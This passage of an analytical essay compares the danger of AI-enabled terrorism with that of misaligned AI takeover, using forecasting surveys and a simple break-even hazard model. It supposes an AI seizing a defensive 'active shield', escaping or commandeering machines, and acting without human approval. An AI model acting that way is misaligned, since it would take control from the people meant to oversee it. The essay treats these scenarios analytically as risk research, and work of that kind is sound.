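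AI can help with each of these steps, and *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's defensive uses deserve at least as much attention as the threats. But much of the progress will help attackers as well as defenders. In one project, described by Hindustan Times, OpenAI linked GPT-5 to robotic equipment at Ginkgo Bioworks. Six rounds of experiments on over 36,000 mixtures cut the cost of a protein's ingredients from $698 to $422 a gram. Savings like that would be useful to a vaccine maker and might also be useful to an attacker.

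### Decentralised defences

Peterson and colleagues want monitoring without a central authority. In the first of three kinds they distinguish, a government watches everyone, which they expect to lead to abuse. In the second, citizens also watch the government, which may limit abuse but leaves nobody with any privacy. They prefer the third, in which a network of automatic monitors reveals nothing to humans unless someone does something that people agreed in advance should trigger an alarm.

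An American intelligence official, William Binney, tried something similar with a programme called Thinthread. It encrypted data about individuals, and nobody could decrypt it unless a judge found probable cause to link the person to a serious crime. The government cancelled the programme shortly before September 11 and eventually replaced it with a similar one that lacked those protections. The precedent is discouraging, because a frightened government may keep the surveillance without the safeguards.

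Peterson and colleagues propose defending against advanced nanotechnology with what Drexler called an "active shield", a network of machines that would detect attacks and physically stop them. The machines would also watch one another and act against any that malfunctioned. Engineers could simulate the shield before anyone could build the weapons, publish the design for everyone to inspect, and get many countries to deploy it at the same time. But the shield would have what Peterson and colleagues call "an effective monopoly of force", so an AI that took control of it would have little need to build an army.

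They therefore treat secure computing as a precondition for the rest of their plan. In their view, engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but the world has invested trillions of dollars in software built without them. They suggest replacing that software gradually, just as cities make old buildings safer against earthquakes during ordinary renovations. They don't expect a disaster to prompt the change, because a panicked company tends to spend more on the methods it already uses.

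Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, also wants defensive technology to advance faster than dangerous technology. He calls his version "coceleration", meaning that safety and capability should both accelerate. He argues that the order of inventions matters, because a missile that could destroy a country might be much less dangerous if every country already had an effective shield. But he warns that there may be "recipes for ruin", instructions for causing a catastrophe simply and cheaply, that no defence can stop. His deliberately implausible example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth. The only protection against such recipes would be not to discover them, which brings back many of Bostrom's problems.

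Nielsen also asks who will pay for defence. Markets supply safety well when customers can see the danger. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year. Sales never recovered, and other manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when harm is slow or falls on everyone. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, with CFCs, chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The damage took decades to discover, and dealing with it required an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Filtering air to protect against a possible future pandemic is closer to the CFC case, because a shop that installs filters pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit.

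The Montreal Protocol is also an encouraging example of global governance without a world police force, but it had an advantage that AI treaties may lack. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, had been working on substitutes for more than a decade and stood to profit from the switch.

### Measures that reduce one risk and raise the other

Alignment is the only one of these defences meant to remove a misaligned AI's reason to attack. It helps against terrorists only if the AI also refuses harmful orders and its users can't remove that refusal.

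| Measure | Effect on the risk from terrorists | Effect on the risk from misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the best models from the public | Lowers it until open models catch up | Changes little, because the developer still runs them |
| DNA screening | Lowers it | Lowers it for biological attacks |
| Mass surveillance run by AI | Lowers it | May raise it, because the AI could misuse the system |
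| Clean air and vaccines | Lower it | Lower it for disease, but not for other attacks |
| Secure software | Lowers it | Lowers it |
| More obedience to the user | Raises it | Lowers it |

Secure software probably has the broadest benefits, since it makes it harder for terrorists to steal a weapon's design and for an AI to escape or seize the machines it needs. Some people hope that brain-computer interfaces and other ways of enhancing human intelligence would help us keep up with a rogue superintelligence, but Nielsen points out that they might also create new ways for people to do harm.

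Automated defence may become the hardest case. Suppose officials need two days to review an AI's plan before they let it respond. If the threat doubles every three days, it grows by about 60 per cent during the review, which may be acceptable to keep humans in charge. If it doubles every six hours, it grows 256-fold in those two days. The faster terrorists can act, the stronger the argument for letting AI respond without human approval, which would give people less chance to stop an AI that is pursuing its own goals.

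## The two risks compared in numbers

Either terrorism or misaligned AI can rank as the greater danger, depending on whether "greater" means more likely, coming sooner, killing more people on average, or more likely to be existential.

An informal survey from 2008 gives an example. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked people at a conference in Oxford to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

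| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |

The participants thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but less than half as likely to kill everyone. They also thought nuclear terrorism was more likely than AI to kill a million people, but far less likely to cause extinction. If we compare the medians, an AI that killed a million people would have about an even chance of killing everyone, while nearly all acts of nuclear terrorism would leave survivors.

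The survey is unusual because it asks about weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, another name for atomically precise manufacturing. Bostrom (2009) wrote that such weapons might "dwarf" thermonuclear bombs and biological weapons in destructiveness. The survey's estimates for these weapons match or exceed those for AI in every column. This isn't clear support for the sceptics, because the question didn't specify who would use the weapons, so the answers cover states as well as terrorists, and perhaps AI too. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn that they left out people who gave no answer, some of whom may have meant zero.

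### Long-range estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known comparison in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in ten from unaligned (misaligned) AI and about one in 30 from engineered pandemics. Both figures are his personal judgements, and the second includes pandemics that states might start, so terrorists account for only part of it.

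In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods) made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. Their median forecasts for the period to 2100 were:

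| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups ranked AI first on both measures, but by different margins. For extinction, the experts' figure for AI was three times their figure for pathogens, while the superforecasters' was 38 times. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's forecasts, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

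The expert figures for pathogens come from only seven experts on biological risk who completed the final survey, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Williams adds that the organisers had recruited partly among people who study existential risk. Other estimates Williams lists for the chance of an extinction-level biological disaster over roughly the next century range from 0.01 per cent to Ord's 3.3 per cent, though they define the disaster in slightly different ways.

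Superforecasters in the tournament expected non-state groups to carry out one biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people by 2050, and the biological experts expected two. For attacks that kill more than 100,000 people, the superforecasters' median was 0.038 attacks and the experts' was zero. Oddly, the experts expected fewer attacks on that scale but gave engineered pathogens a hundred times the superforecasters' chance of causing extinction. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their answers, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If the second explanation is right, some of the risk in the pathogen rows comes from misaligned AI.

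Some of the most quoted figures combine the two risks, so they cannot show which is greater. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50 per cent, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend such events. Neither question separated an AI acting on its own from a person using one. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something will go catastrophically wrong also includes deliberate misuse, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out.

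### Recent estimates for the next few years

More recent studies of biological risk give yearly figures. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025, in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it within months of the survey.

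The experts also thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies guarded against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers.

After learning how little AI had helped novices in the laboratory trial, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues cut their median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. But their forecasts varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005 to 1 per cent before the trial's results came out. The estimates also include accidental leaks, so terrorism is only part of this risk.

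*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates only the risk from lone terrorists. It puts the chance that one of them will cause an epidemic at 0.1 per cent a year, which might rise to 0.6 per cent if AI enabled many more science students to make a dangerous virus and helped with planning an attack. Another edition of the report gives 0.15 and 1 per cent, and equates the increase with 12,000 extra deaths a year on average. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

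*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of misuse and misalignment. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers.

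| Risk | If current practices continue | With practical, affordable precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |

The figure for misuse seems slightly higher than the figure for misalignment, but the comparison is rough. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and technical failures, so it can't be assigned to either risk. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers governments' weapons programmes as well as lone attackers, and a costly enough cyberattack would count even if nobody died. The 95 per cent interval for weapons and cyberattacks, from 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, also includes the figure for misalignment. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the two figures come from partly different groups of people.

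Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts have no track record in forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than others in their field. A 21 per cent chance over five years is about 4.7 per cent a year, or 16 times the 0.3 per cent that other experts gave for a large epidemic. Much of that gap may come from what each study counts. The threshold is 100,000 deaths in the epidemic forecasts and a million in the Delphi study, which also counts financial and political harm. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" only for disasters that affect about a tenth of humanity.

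None of these estimates assumes that physical change has become fast and cheap. The epidemic forecasts are for 2028 and the Delphi study ends in 2030, which is probably too soon for that to happen. The long-range estimates include the possibility, weighted by how likely each person thought it was. Suppose the participants in 2008 thought nanotechnology weapons had a one in three chance of existing by 2100. Their 5 per cent estimate for extinction caused by them would then imply a 15 per cent risk in a world that had such weapons. Nobody asked them for that figure, or for the chance of an AI takeover in the same world.

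### A break-even model

A simple model can treat terrorism as a yearly hazard, because new people can try every year. If h is the yearly rate of successful attacks above some chosen size, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−ht).

Misalignment is more like a single gamble, because copies of the same system tend to make the same choice. Let p be the chance that the first systems able to take over are misaligned and succeed. The two risks are equally likely after T years, when

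1 − e^(−hT) = p, so T = −ln(1 − p) / h

Before then, takeover is the more likely of the two. Afterwards, terrorism is. The table gives T in years:

| | h = 0.1% a year | h = 0.3% a year | h = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 10 | 3.4 | 1 |
| p = 10% | 105 | 35 | 10.5 |
| p = 50% | 693 | 231 | 69 |

Two people could therefore agree on both numbers and still disagree about which danger is more likely, because one is thinking about the next 20 years and the other about the next century. Disagreement about h matters just as much. If p is 10 per cent, the range for h in the survey by Parry and colleagues, 0.005 to 1 per cent, would put T anywhere between 10.5 and 2,100 years.

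Which danger is likely to come first also depends on when AI becomes able to take over. Suppose it gains that ability in ten years, with p at 10 per cent and h at 1 per cent. Terrorists have a 9.5 per cent chance of striking before then, and the chance of a takeover without an earlier attack is about 9 per cent, so the two are almost equally likely to come first.

Smaller attacks would probably come sooner. The superforecasters forecast one attack with more than 1,000 deaths by 2050, which is a rate of about 3.6 per cent a year, or a 30 per cent chance within ten years. So one can consistently believe that terrorists using biology will do serious harm before any AI does and that AI takeover is the more likely way for civilisation to end.

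### Deaths and permanence

Misaligned AI has a higher expected death toll than terrorism unless takeover is extremely unlikely, which is the opposite of the sceptics' ranking. If the yearly chance of a terrorist attack, h, is 1 per cent and an attack kills 1.4 million people on average, the expected toll is 14,000 a year, or 700,000 over 50 years. If the chance of AI takeover, p, is 10 per cent and half of all takeovers kill everyone, the expected toll is 400 million. At the same h, terrorist attacks would have to kill an average of 800 million people each to match that within 50 years. Even if p were only 0.1 per cent, the expected toll from takeover would be 4 million, nearly six times that from terrorism.

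This calculation depends on how many takeovers are deadly. An AI that kept people alive to work for it might kill relatively few, but humanity would still permanently lose control of its future. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk should therefore use a different weight.

Let s be the share of terrorist attacks that turn out to be existential, and k the share of takeovers that do. The break-even time becomes

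T = −ln(1 − kp) / (sh)

With p at 10 per cent, h at 1 per cent and k at 90 per cent, the result depends enormously on s:

| Share of attacks that are existential (s) | Years until the existential risks are equal |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.4 |
| 20% | 47 |
| 1% | 943 |
| 0.1% | 9,430 |

The tournament gives a rough idea of s for the very worst attacks. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at one eightieth of the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and experts put it at a third. Most of the yearly estimates are for attacks that kill about 100,000 people. For those attacks s must be far smaller, so it would be a mistake to combine h from those estimates with s from the tournament.

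The same division understates k because extinction does not include a permanent takeover that leaves people alive. In the tournament, the estimated chance that AI would cause extinction was between a sixth and a quarter of the estimated chance that it would cause a catastrophe.

### What cheap physical power does to the inputs

Fast, cheap manufacturing would change all four inputs:

| Input | Likely change | Reason |
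|---|---|---|
| h, yearly rate of attacks | Rises, perhaps greatly | More people have the means and fewer of them fail, unless defences keep up |
| s, share of attacks that are existential | Probably rises | One attack can reach more of the world, though shelters and vaccines also get cheaper |
| p, chance of takeover | Rises | A misaligned AI is more likely to win and has less reason to wait |
| k, share of takeovers that are existential | Rises slightly | The AI no longer needs people to keep its machines running |

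Nobody knows the size of these changes, but some invented numbers show how they interact. The next table gives the chance of an existential catastrophe over 50 years, with k fixed at 90 per cent:

| World | h | s | p | From terrorists | From takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and expensive | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.005% | 1.8% |
| Fast and cheap, most attacks survivable | 10% | 1% | 10% | 4.9% | 9% |
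| Fast and cheap, deadlier attacks | 10% | 5% | 10% | 22% | 9% |
| The same, with a stronger AI | 10% | 5% | 30% | 22% | 27% |

The risk from terrorism is about a thousand times higher in the second row than in the first, while the risk from takeover is only five times higher. Takeover is still the greater risk because it was so much larger in the first row. Raising s from 1 to 5 per cent makes terrorism the greater risk, and then also raising p to 30 per cent makes takeover the greater risk again.

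The sceptics are therefore right that cheap physical power could make terrorists the greater danger, but only if h rises a lot, the chance of takeover rises by a much smaller proportion, and a fair share of attacks are the kind from which civilisation can't recover. On the tournament's figures, even if terrorists caused every engineered pandemic, cheap physical power would have to multiply their chance of causing extinction by three times as much as it multiplied AI's to reverse the experts' ranking, and by 38 times as much to reverse the superforecasters'.

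Of the four inputs, s probably matters most to the existential comparison. A high h with a low s means a long series of attacks that civilisation survives. In the second row, terrorists would succeed about five times in 50 years if nobody responded. In reality, governments would respond to the first attack by restricting the machines, building defences or watching people much more closely, and h would fall. If s is high, the first successful attack may end civilisation before anyone can learn from it. A sceptic who wants to rank terrorists first should therefore argue mainly that a single cheap attack could end civilisation, not just that many people would like to attack.

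If the only question is which danger is more likely to cause a disaster of any kind, h matters most. If h is 10 per cent a year, the cumulative chance of a terrorist disaster exceeds a 10 per cent chance of AI takeover after about a year, and a 50 per cent chance after about seven.

### Objections to the model

All the numbers are guesses, and forecasters have already been wrong in both directions. AI matched top virologists years earlier than they expected, but novices using AI did much worse in the laboratory than forecast. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks such as cybercrime, where people can draw on past cases. The model can help someone see which beliefs lead to which ranking, but it can't establish whether those beliefs are true.

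The hazard from terrorism is also unlikely to stay constant. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate the yearly risk of a genetically engineered pandemic. Both superforecasters and experts expected this risk to be higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030 (nearly twice as high, for the experts) and to decline after 2050.

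When h changes from year to year, the two risks become equal once the yearly rates add up to −ln(1 − p), which is about 0.105 when p is 10 per cent. If a new technology raises h to 1 per cent for five years and better defences then reduce it to 0.05 per cent, the cumulative risk from terrorism takes about 116 years to equal the risk from takeover, compared with 10.5 years if h stays at 1 per cent. A short dangerous period may therefore matter much less than the sceptics fear, unless h or s is very high during that period.

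The two risks also affect each other. A successful AI takeover would change or end the threat from terrorists. A terrorist attack could delay AI by destroying data centres, or make takeover easier by frightening governments into handing surveillance and defence to AI. Research that makes AI more obedient to its users lowers p but may raise h. People who estimate h and p separately can easily combine an h that assumes AI is obedient with a p that assumes alignment has failed.

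Finally, misalignment may not be a single gamble. Developers keep building new systems, and each one might have goals that its predecessors lacked. If new systems add a yearly hazard m on top of the original p, the break-even time for likelihood becomes

T = −ln(1 − p) / (h − m)

With p at 10 per cent, h at 1 per cent and m at 0.5 per cent, T doubles to about 21 years. If m is as large as h, the risk from terrorism never catches up with the risk from misalignment. The size of m depends on how much the systems have in common. When a company trains each model much like the last, a new one will tend to share its predecessor's flaws or its good behaviour, so most of the risk comes from the first model. If a model is trained with a new method, or by a new developer with lower standards, its risk depends less on how earlier models turned out.

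At the other extreme, p might be zero and all the risk from misalignment might come from m. There would then be no break-even time, because the risk with the higher yearly rate would remain greater for as long as the rates held. On this reading, the Delphi figures give about 4.7 per cent a year for weapons and cyberattacks and 3.7 per cent for AI pursuing its own goals. Misuse would be the greater risk from the first year, although the misuse figure includes states as well as terrorists.
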